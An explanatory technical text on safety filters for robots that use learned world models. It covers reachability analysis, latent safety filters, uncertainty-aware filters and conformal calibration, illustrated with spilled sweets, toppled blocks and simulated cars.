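A dropped cup is a nearly ideal example for a robot to learn from. The robot can see and feel the cup slip, the fall follows almost immediately, and a plastic cup survives hundreds of attempts. Safe-Guard's imagined pictures also helped most with this type of hazard, loss of support. A valuable vase can break only once, so the robot can practise with something of similar shape and weight instead, although what it learns may not carry over to the vase.

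A robot can knock over a kettle of cold water as often as necessary to learn when it tips and how far and how quickly the water spreads, but it cannot learn from this that hot water scalds people. Hot and cold kettles may look identical on camera, and recordings of both spills would show nothing worse than a wet floor. A person has to tell the robot that temperature matters, and the robot needs a sensor that can measure it.

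The harm from toxic fumes is hard to learn from interaction data. If a cleaning robot mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner, the mixture produces chlorine gas. The robot's world model may predict the pouring perfectly, and the camera images may look ordinary. Safe-Guard's test questions cover only about the next second, plus half a second for a falling object, so this harm would come too late to count. A safety critic would also give it almost no weight. For a robot that acts 15 times a second, a minute is 900 steps, and even with $\gamma$ at 0.99, harm that is certain to occur in a minute has a value of about 0.0001. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would remove the discounting, but the critic would still need a label, and without a gas sensor nothing in the recording would supply it. A written warning on the bottle is a far better source of knowledge about this hazard.

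A child's hand is the hardest case because the robot could detect contact with it quite well, but nobody can let it practise. Simulation partly solves this. Shan and colleagues' program moved simulated knives towards a person's hand and labelled contact as dangerous, so the robot could learn to recognise such movements without hurting anyone. But the label came from a rule the researchers had written for knives. They would need separate rules for a drawer closing on small fingers and for a grip that is harmless to an adult but too strong for a child. Simulated hands also move only as programmed, while a real child may suddenly reach for something.

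## Looking ahead to stop an action before it causes harm

A robot with a world model can check an action before carrying it out. It predicts the result of the action chunk that its task policy proposes, applies a classifier to the prediction, and stops if the result looks bad. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) tested this check on a real two-armed robot. Its classifier checks for failed grasps rather than harm, but a classifier for spills could replace it.

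### Checking one action chunk

The robot's task policy imitates human demonstrations and sends 30 commands a second. ContactGuard searches the upcoming commands for one that closes the gripper, and half a second before that moment it runs a check:

1. A fixed encoder compresses the images from three cameras into a latent state of 384 numbers.
2. The transition model predicts the next 30 steps under the planned commands, up to half a second after the gripper closes.
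3. The classifier calculates the probability of a failed grasp from the last predicted latent state.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the robot stops with its gripper still open.

All this takes about 22 milliseconds, which fits within the 33 milliseconds between commands. The transition model learned from unlabelled recordings, so only the classifier needed labels. About 250 labelled grasps per task were enough, because the classifier just computes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers and converts it into a probability.

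If a robot aborts a grasp, nobody finds out whether the grasp would have failed. So in the tests, the robot paused for five seconds whenever the probability was too high, then carried out the grasp anyway. The table compares ContactGuard with a system that skips the prediction and calculates the probability directly from the current latent state and the planned commands.

| | ContactGuard: failed grasps flagged | Successful grasps flagged | Without prediction: failed grasps flagged | Successful grasps flagged |
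|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 11 of 28 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 15 of 22 | 4 of 28 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Across all four tasks, ContactGuard flagged 82 of 94 failed grasps and raised 13 false alarms, while the other system flagged 66 and raised 20. Both systems had the same camera images and commands. ContactGuard probably did better because it had already learned from unlabelled recordings what commands do, while the other system had to learn this from a few hundred labelled grasps.

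A monitor like this could predict failure from how risky a scene looks, without using the commands. To test for this, the researchers kept the images from successful grasps but swapped in commands from failed ones. The estimated probability of failure rose in 64–94% of cases, depending on the task, so the monitor does respond to the planned action.

ContactGuard cannot finish the task after it aborts. It also covers only events whose outcome the next action chunk determines, which is a serious limitation for a robot holding an open bag.

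### When harm is already unavoidable

Suppose the robot checks a one-second chunk of actions that pulls up the closed end of the bag, and the sweets start to fall out half a second after the chunk ends. The predicted result shows the bag tipping with all the sweets still inside, so the classifier correctly finds no spill and the robot carries out the chunk. By the next check, every chunk the robot could choose ends in a spill.

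The bag is then outside the failure set, because nothing has spilled yet, but inside the *unsafe set*, which contains every situation in which the robot can no longer avoid the harm. An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a situation where disaster is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h, for example, has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

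Predicting further ahead is only a partial solution. Prediction errors grow with every step, and the robot also has to assume what it will do after the chunk. If it assumes that its arm will keep pulling, it will reject pulls that it could still have corrected. To judge a chunk correctly, the robot has to know whether any continuation would keep the sweets in the bag.

### Working backwards from the spill

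*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* is a method from control engineering that finds the unsafe set by working backwards from the failure set. It assigns a value $V$ to every state using the *safety Bellman equation*:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

Here $z$ is the present state, $a$ is an action, and $f(z,a)$ is the state that follows. The *margin* $\ell(z)$ is negative if the harm has happened and positive if it has not. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from now on if it always chooses the safest action. If even this margin is negative, the state is in the unsafe set.

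The maximum is there because the robot can choose its action. The minimum means that a single spill counts, however well everything goes afterwards.

The bag example has five situations. When the bag is resting, the robot can leave it there or start lifting it slowly. During a slow lift, the robot can put the bag down, continue or speed up. During a fast lift, it can slow down or keep pulling, which makes the bag tip. Once the bag is tipping, every action leads to a spill.

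| Situation | Margin $\ell$ | Possible next situations | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 2 | At rest, slow lift | min{2, 2} = 2 |
| Slow lift | 1.5 | At rest, slow lift, fast lift | min{1.5, 2} = 1.5 |
| Fast lift | 1 | Slow lift, tipping | min{1, 1.5} = 1 |
| Tipping | 0.5 | Spilled | min{0.5, −1} = −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The calculation starts at the bottom. A tipping bag has a positive margin because nothing has fallen out yet, but its only possible future has a value of −1, so its value is also −1. A fast lift could lead to tipping, but the robot can still slow down. The better of these two options has a value of 1.5, which is higher than the lift's own margin of 1, so the lift's value is 1.

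The unsafe set depends on what the robot can do. If the arm were too weak to slow down a heavy bag, a fast lift would always lead to tipping, and its value would drop to −1. A slow lift would still have a value of 1.5.

The safety critic in *Recovery RL* would rate fast lifts as risky if half of this robot's fast lifts ended in a spill, but $V$ stays at 1 as long as the robot can slow down.

### The switching rule

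A *safety filter* uses $V$ to decide whether the robot carries out the proposed action:

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(z) & \text{if } V(f(z, \pi_{\text{task}}(z))) > \epsilon \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The task policy proposes the action $\pi_{\text{task}}(z)$. The *safety policy* provides $\pi_{\text{safe}}(z)$, the action that leads to the state with the highest value. The threshold is $\epsilon$.

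Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the arm is lifting the bag fast, and the task policy proposes to keep pulling. The predicted next situation is tipping, with a value of −1, so the robot slows down instead. If the task policy had proposed to slow down, the predicted value would have been 1.5 and the filter would have allowed the action. The rule doesn't refer to the task, so the same filter works for a learned policy or a person steering the arm.

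In theory a threshold of 0 is enough. Engineers usually set it higher to allow for delays and small errors in $V$, but a higher threshold can also rule out safe actions. With a threshold of 1.2, the robot could never lift the bag fast, although a fast lift does no harm as long as the robot slows down in time.

### Learning the filter from recordings

When a few numbers fully describe the situation, a computer can calculate $V$ on a grid. Three numbers with 100 possible values each give a million cells. But a latent state with 544 entries gives $10^{544}$ cells even with ten values per entry, which is too many to calculate $V$ exactly.

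The *latent safety filter* of Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximates $V$ with a neural network. A world model replaces $f$, and a failure classifier replaces $\ell$. Reinforcement learning then trains the value function and the safety policy on sequences that the world model generates, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets to add to the spills already recorded.

Training pushes the classifier's output above a small positive number for safe observations and below the matching negative number for harmful ones. Any output beyond those limits is equally good. The learned margin separates spilled from not spilled, but it need not fall gradually from 2 to 0.5 as the bag gets closer to tipping, so the warning has to come from $V$.

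To make the training settle on a single answer, the researchers use a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(f(z,a))\right\}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the tipping bag's value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85 instead of −1. The change matters more when the spill is further away. If a bag is certain to spill in 11 steps and has a margin of 0.5 at every step until then, its value is slightly above zero, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would treat it as safe. A robot that acts 15 times a second takes those 11 steps in less than a second. Nakamura and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9999, so the same error arises only when the spill is about 11,000 steps, or 12 minutes, away.

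### Driving around an obstacle

In the test with the vehicle and the round obstacle, the researchers could check the learned filter against the exact unsafe set. They could calculate this set on a grid because the vehicle's position and heading are only three numbers. The vehicle always moves at one metre per second and can steer left, steer right or go straight. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is too close to the obstacle and heading for it, it cannot avoid a collision.

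The latent filter learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, observing only a camera image and the heading. A comparison filter learned $V$ by the same method but had the vehicle's exact position, the true equations of motion and the true failure set.

The two filters were almost equally good at telling safe states from unsafe ones. The latent filter had an F1 score of 0.984 and the comparison filter 0.987, where 1 is a perfect score. The latent filter's mistakes were less dangerous because it rated only about 1% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the comparison filter, but it raised more false alarms.

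A safety filter must avoid danger as well as recognise it, so the researchers also let the safety policies steer from 250 starting points where an exact controller could always avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's policy avoided it from 240 and the comparison policy from 246.

In another test, they removed all right turns from the recordings. The resulting filter was too cautious because it rated a state as unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. In the safety Bellman equation, $V$ depends on the best available action, so removing an action can lower $V$ but never raise it. Other gaps in the data can be more harmful. Without any recorded spills, the value of a sharp pull on the bag would have been too high.

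### Lifting a block between two others

In the simulated block task, the robot had learned to lift a green block even when that meant toppling a red one. An exact solution was not possible for this task, but one recorded sequence shows how the states the value function marks as unsafe differ from those the failure classifier marks as harmful. Halfway through the sequence, the gripper pushed the red blocks too hard. The value function marked the situation as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected harm only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

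The researchers then compared the latent filter with a safety critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. Here, too, the critic assumed that the robot would act as safely as possible after the proposed action, so the comparison was fairly even. The critic rejected any action whose estimated risk was above a limit. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

| | Green block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Neither |
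|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled a block in 10 runs with the latent filter and in 11 or 14 with the critic, depending on the critic's limit. Differences that small could be chance. The two methods differed more in how often they left the task unfinished. With the stricter limit, the critic came close to the latent filter on safety only by keeping the robot from lifting anything in 35 of 50 runs. The latent filter never did that, but the robot still toppled a block in one run in five.

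### Keeping the sweets in the bag

The lead researcher labelled the 1,300 recordings with the Skittles bag by hand in about two and a half hours. In each recording with a spill, the researcher marked the first image that showed it, and every later image counted as harmful.

The researchers first had a person operate the arm by remote control. Without the filter, the person could grab the bag by its closed end, pull it up sharply and spill the sweets. With the filter, the arm did not carry out the sharp pull. When the person moved the bag from side to side by its closed end, the filter only slowed the movement. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. A hand-written ban on touching the closed end would have blocked the harmless sideways movement too.

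They then tested the same filter on two learned policies, running each one 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it. The policy that had learned from sealed bags spilled sweets in 11 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those four, it lost a single Skittle, and in the other it lost 24% of the bag. The second policy had learned from careful lifts by the middle of the bag. It spilled one Skittle in each set of 15 runs, which suggests that the filter rarely interferes with a policy that is already safe.

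A drop from 11 to 4 is unlikely to be chance, but 15 runs are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail in a kitchen. The researchers also measured only spills and do not report how often the careless policy still lifted the bag once the filter was correcting it.

Another practical drawback is that the filter acts only at the last moment, then moves the robot away from the danger as strongly as it can. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safe robot manipulation, warns that such abrupt switches can disrupt the task, and points to newer methods that correct actions more smoothly.

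### A new constraint from a picture

A filter that has learned to prevent spills protects against nothing else. If the robot had to empty the bag so that someone could sort the sweets, it would need a different filter, and the researchers would have to train a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by letting the user show the robot a picture of what must not happen. In the main test, an arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, and an area of the table may be off limits in one run and the target in the next.

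The picture replaces the fixed failure classifier. The encoder turns it into a latent state $z_c$, and the margin measures how little the present state resembles it:

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\text{sim}(\tilde{z}, \tilde{z}_c)$$

The similarity runs from −1 to 1. A state belongs to the failure set if its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. If $\delta$ is −0.8, for example, any state with a similarity of at least 0.8 belongs to the failure set. During training, the program repeatedly picks random images from the recordings and treats them as forbidden, so the value function learns to handle many possible constraints.

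The tildes stand for an extra step, in which a small network trained to keep only the relevant features, such as where the chocolates lie, processes the latent states. This step is needed because two latent states can be similar for reasons unrelated to the danger. In a driving test like the one above, the filter rated 48% of unsafe states as safe without this step and 8% with it.

AnySafe's flexibility reduced its accuracy very little in the driving test. Over 50 different pictures, it had an F1 score of 0.971, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained for a single obstacle. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 92% of the starting points, and the single-obstacle filter's policy did so from 91%.

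On the real arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeps that headed for a forbidden area. AnySafe kept the chocolates out more reliably than a set of three fixed filters, each for its own part of the table. When the researchers chose an area between two of those parts, none of the fixed filters classified it as forbidden. Nobody had trained them for that area, but a household robot would face the same situation whenever its owner changed their mind about what was off limits.

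Conformal calibration sets $\delta$ using pairs of images labelled by whether they show the same failure. On the real arm, the researchers chose $\delta$ so that the similarity measure recognises at least 90% of failures on average. This guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but the filter applies the threshold to the value function. The researchers justify this by proving that subtracting the same number from every margin subtracts that number from every value, so changing the threshold does not require retraining. However, the proof assumes that $V$ is calculated perfectly.

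The method also works only for pictures similar to those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn which similarities matter. A picture can show only visible harm, so a robot could not learn from one to avoid a hot kettle.

### What the mathematics guarantees

If $f$, $\ell$ and $V$ are all exact and the filter's threshold is 0, a robot that starts in a state with a positive value will never cause the harm. $V(z)$ is the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\max_a V(f(z,a))$, so when it is positive, both of these are positive too. A positive $\ell(z)$ means that the harm has not happened. The maximum is at least as large as $V(z)$, so at least one action leads to a state with the same value or a higher one, and the safety policy chooses that action. The filter lets a proposed action pass only if it also leads to a positive value. The value therefore stays positive at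 every step, even if the task policy proposes actions that would cause a spill.

The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. For world models that predict several possible futures, Nakamura and colleagues average the values of those futures. Suppose lifting a bag of sweets leaves it safely at rest nine times in ten, with a value of 2, and spills the sweets one time in ten, with a value of −1. The average is 1.7, so the filter allows the lift despite the risk of a spill. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several predictions instead, which would be more cautious.

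A latent safety filter also replaces every exact part with a learned one. Even a perfect solution of the learned equation would show only that the robot does its best to avoid harm in its own model of the world. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees". The lack of guarantees is easier to support than the claim that the filters are indispensable, because each learned part can introduce errors.

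The value function is the easiest source of error to isolate. In the driving test, the comparison filter had the exact states, motion and failure set, but its policy still hit the obstacle from 4 of 250 starting points where an exact controller could have avoided it. Those collisions can only come from approximating $V$ and the safety policy.

Errors in the failure classifier carry back to earlier states, just as correct warnings do. If the classifier mistakes a spill for a full bag, the robot will also treat the tipping that led to the spill as safe. If the classifier mistakes a harmless state for a spill, the robot will refuse every action that would inevitably lead to that state.

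An inaccurate transition model can put the boundary of the unsafe set in the wrong place. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated robot arm that must place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The latent safety filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, which is the mistake that reachability analysis is meant to prevent. To compensate, they measure the error in the model's recent predictions and use the lowest value among all latent states within about that distance of the new prediction. This reduced accidents, but they say it does not formally guarantee safety.

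The encoder may also drop information that the filter needs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block that was visible only in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's encoder had dropped the block from its latent states, and a filter that used those states gave the same verdict on both scenes in every pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, told the two scenes apart in 86% of the pairs.

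Conformal calibration can restore a weaker guarantee. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and both came very close to that rate. But the rate is an average over all dangers, and the results that went into it differed greatly.

| | World model's encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Collisions with the block accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
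| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The filter with the world model's encoder met its target mainly by rejecting many safe actions, both near the walls and elsewhere. It missed about one in seven of the collisions that the block would cause. These results come from a single simulated maze, so the exact figures may not apply to other robots.

The calibrated bound also requires a backup action that keeps the robot safe whenever the filter rejects a proposed action. In the maze, the ball can brake, but a robot holding an open bag by its closed end may have no equally reliable way to stop.

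In principle, a robot can compensate for some of these errors by keeping a margin from the unsafe set. Mootz and colleagues describe one margin for the transition model's error and another for differences in safety between situations that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state of the world, which for the bag includes the position of every sweet inside it.

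## Recognising situations the robot has not learned about

A latent safety filter relies on its world model's predictions even in situations the model has no data on. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated car that must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training recordings never show the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into it, the images showed the car reaching the rectangle and then jumping to a safe place. A failure classifier would label the last image safe, so the filter would let the car drive on.

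The model probably does this because it has learned to produce latent states like those in its recordings, where the car is always outside the rectangle. Checking whether the predicted situation looks familiar therefore doesn't help much, because the wrong prediction looks familiar too. The robot has to check whether it has data on taking that action in the present situation.

Seo and colleagues tested this in a setting where the car had to stay out of two strips and all 1,000 recorded drives were safe. A filter rated 44% of the unsafe states as safe when it checked only how familiar the latent states were. Checking each state together with the action lowered this to 12%, and the researchers' own method lowered it to 5%.

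### Lack of data and chance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose a certain pull on the bag of sweets spills half the time. After 1,000 recordings of this pull, the robot still can't predict whether the next one will spill, but it has a good estimate of the odds. More recordings would not help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from chance. If the robot has never lifted a stiff, papery bag, it has no good estimate of the odds either, and more recordings would help a lot. This second kind, called *epistemic uncertainty*, shows which situations the robot has not learned about.

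To estimate it, Seo and colleagues train an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that do the same job and learn from the same recordings but start from different random numbers. Where there are many recordings, training pushes all the predictors towards the same answer. Where there are none, nothing does, so their answers tend to differ. The car had ten predictors and the robot arms in later tests had five. Each one predicts a range of possible next latent states, and the width of the range accounts for chance. The disagreement $u$ is what remains after subtracting that part:

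$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of predictors, $p_k$ is the prediction of the $k$-th one, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. The table shows this calculation for four predictors that predict only whether the sweets will spill.

| | Predicted chance of a spill | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the four | Disagreement $u$ |
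|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-recorded pull with a random result | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar bag | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a robot that used only the average could not tell them apart. (The researchers use a variant of entropy that a computer can calculate quickly for whole latent states. It gives the same values in this example.)

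### Setting the threshold

The robot also needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Feldman and colleagues set the threshold of their warning system from recorded accidents, but nobody has recordings of hazards the robot has never met. Seo and colleagues therefore set theirs by applying conformal calibration to recordings of familiar situations that they kept out of training.

Suppose there are 99 of these held-out trajectories and the allowed error rate is 5%. For each trajectory, the program calculates a score, which is the level of disagreement that only the top 5% of its steps exceed. This prevents a few noisy steps from deciding the result. The program then sorts the 99 scores and takes the one in position

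$$\lceil (99+1)(1-0.05) \rceil = 95$$

The threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new score can fall in any of 100 places in this order, and only five of them are above the threshold, so the chance that the program wrongly treats a familiar trajectory as unfamiliar is at most 5%. However, a trajectory of 200 steps can contain ten steps above the threshold without counting as an error, so the filter may interrupt more than 5% of familiar trajectories.

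The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit missed hazards. If the program replaced each trajectory's score with a random number, the guarantee would still hold, because the program would raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar trajectories. But it would also flag only about 5% of the unfamiliar ones and miss the rest. How many unknown hazards the robot catches depends on whether the predictors disagree about them.

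In the car test, the calibrated threshold worked well, and moving it in either direction made one type of error much more common. Raising it by 0.3 caused the filter to rate 56% of unsafe states as safe, up from 5%. Lowering it by 0.3 caused the filter to reject 15% of safe states, up from 7%.

### Treating the unknown as a hazard

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats a step that the model cannot predict reliably as if it were a spill. It does this by changing the margin:

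$$\tilde{\ell}(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the threshold for disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive number that sets the scale. The new margin is negative if the harm has happened or if the disagreement is above the threshold. The safety Bellman equation carries these negative margins back to earlier steps. If every way of continuing a fast lift leads to steps where the disagreement is above the threshold, the fast lift gets a negative value, and the robot slows down before it reaches them.

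This also deals with the jumping car, because a safe-looking image at the end cannot make up for an uncertain step before it.

Sometimes even the safety policy's action leads to too much disagreement. The researchers propose that the robot then stop and ask a person for help. They tried this with a robot arm that removed blocks from a Jenga tower. When they changed the colour of the block it had to remove, disagreement stayed low and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot stopped.

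In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle after training on 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. The plain filter rated 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting points, the car avoided the obstacle in 63% of runs with the plain filter and 82% with UNISafe. This advantage came from gaps in the data. With 500 random drives instead of 50, both filters were equally accurate at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

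Areas outside the picture were safe but missing from the recordings, so the UNISafe filter would have treated them as dangerous. The researchers prevented this by using the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A household robot would usually have no such information about which unfamiliar situations are harmless.

### Plucking a block and playing Jenga

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each system from 1,000 random starting positions.

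| | Removed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Share of time the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. The version in the last row, which did not separate chance from lack of data, failed slightly less often, though the difference could be luck, and it left 28% of the runs unfinished. The filter trained only on successes had to treat every kind of failure as unknown and did hardly better than the plain filter, so detecting unfamiliar situations evidently doesn't replace examples of harm.

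Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe as safe without being overly cautious. That description is fair for this task policy, because the arm completed slightly more runs with UNISafe than with any other filter. The description is less convincing for a second task policy, which imitated 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe reduced that policy's failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. The plain filter increased the policy's failures to 51%, so a filter that is wrong about unfamiliar situations can be worse than no filter.

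One could also use disagreement when training the task policy, by subtracting points for steps the model is unsure about. A policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs. With UNISafe added, it failed in 26%.

The Jenga test used a real robot arm and 720 recordings: 150 of random movements that touched nothing, 480 successes and 90 collapses. The researchers then replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. They set the plain filter's threshold higher to give it a better chance, but the robot still failed in 82% of the replays with that filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

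This difference is very large and comes from real hardware, but the replays measure only whether the filter prevents a collapse, not whether the robot can still finish a game. The blocks were also always in nearly the same arrangement. The researchers say that UNISafe can detect when an entirely different arrangement is unfamiliar, but cannot reliably protect the tower.

### When all the predictors are wrong together

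Disagreement in an ensemble measures how much its predictors differ from each other, not how far their predictions are from what actually happens. If they all make the same mistake, the disagreement is low and the robot treats the prediction as reliable.

Cao and Bansal produced this confident error with another simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 normal drives, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All the predictors had learned the normal speed, so they all predicted nearly the same position, behind where the car actually was. Their disagreement was about the same inside the patch as outside it and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

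Another filter, ACoFi, also failed in this test. It becomes more cautious when its value function disagrees with the value calculated from the next step, but it found no disagreement for several steps after the car entered the patch. Both values came from a value function trained in the same wrong model, so they could agree even when both were wrong for the actual road.

Long predictions have a related problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-type world models, the type UNISafe also uses. They trained models for four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a hopping leg, and had each model predict 50 steps without new images. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

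When a prediction started from an unfamiliar situation, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar situations, even though the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the model's predictions drift towards situations that are common in its training data, where the predictors agree. The jumping car looks like an extreme case of this. They compared this model with one that predicts positions and speeds directly instead of latent states. That model's predictions became very unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was easy to notice.

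UNISafe should catch the first of these errors, because a single uncertain step makes the value negative. The predictions that started from familiar situations are more worrying. Their errors also grew, but disagreement was low throughout, so no step would have triggered the filter. UNISafe's value function for the robot arm learned from predicted sequences of up to 30 steps, which is long enough for such errors to build up.

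Berger and colleagues also found that the models predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. They suspect that the common situations the predictions drift towards are mostly ones where the body is doing well. If the same is true of safety, the errors would tend to make actions look safer than they are. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from looking at plots of individual predictions, and the researchers call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. They have not tested other types of world model, such as those with a fixed image encoder.

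### Learning from errors during operation

A robot can find out that a prediction was wrong by waiting for the next image. Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent state $\hat{z}_t$ that the model predicted with the latent state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

These errors set the radius within which the filter looks for the worst value. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.6, but some state within the radius has a value of −0.1. The plain filter would allow the action, while Cao and Bansal's filter would replace it.

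To set the radius, they use a method called *adaptive conformal inference*. Ordinary conformal calibration sets a threshold once, before the robot starts. The adaptive version keeps changing it according to the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't. The radius is large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. In their experiments, the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.05, so the filter starts by aiming to cover 80% of errors. After one error outside the radius, $\alpha_t$ drops to 0.16 and the filter aims for 84%. After one error inside the radius, it aims for 79%. A fixed upper limit keeps the radius from growing so large that it includes latent states with no physical meaning. At the start, when there are few errors to go by, the filter uses this upper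 limit.

The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the worst value within it fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded throws in 480 runs, divided among four filters. In some runs, the robot jerked the tomato out of the pan, and both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. In others, the world model received its images ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late. The late images looked normal, and in one example from the paper, the disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold. The best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

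In a simulated task with a globe and a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images. However, it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and repeatedly switched to the safety policy, which left the arm stuck. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task more often because it becomes cautious only when predictions turn out to be wrong, rather than whenever a situation is unfamiliar.

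Their filter has only a weak guarantee about how often the error exceeds the radius. For a ten-second run with the settings used on the real arm, it gives a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 56% of the steps. The guarantee does not directly cover accidents, and it assumes that the run resembles the calibration data. The experiments are much better evidence for the filter than this guarantee.

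A filter that learns from prediction errors also needs an error to occur before the harm does. The car spent some time on the slippery patch before it reached the obstacle, so errors could appear in time. With an unfamiliar bag of sweets, the first clear error might come when the bag is already tipping. The filter measures error by comparing the predicted latent state with the new one. If the encoder leaves out an object, both states lack it, and they may match until the robot hits the object.

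### Details missing from the latent state

The world model in Mootz and colleagues' simulated maze had this problem, because its encoder dropped the block that the ball had to avoid. In 116 of their 600 pairs of scenes, the filter accepted the push in both scenes, although the push caused a collision in one of them. In the other 484, it refused both pushes, although one was safe. If two scenes have the same latent state, no classifier or ensemble that takes that state as its input can distinguish them, whatever the threshold.

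Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely.

Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. They group recorded actions with known outcomes into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If one cell contains 40 safe actions and one dangerous action, and another contains 60 safe actions and no dangerous ones, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block the dangerous action only by also blocking the 40 safe ones.

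With 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's own encoder and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The researchers also tried adding the safety labels to the world model's training, which is simpler than building a second encoder, but this barely helped. The overlap was still 94–96%, and the filter distinguished the two scenes in only 10% of the pairs. UNISafe's world model also learns from failure labels, but it may keep more detail because, unlike the maze model, it must also reconstruct camera images.

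Lowering the miss rate also increases refusals of safe actions more when the filter has a poor latent state. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the share of dangerous actions they would accept from 2% to 0.2%, refusals of safe actions rose from 30% to 67% with the world model's encoder and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder.

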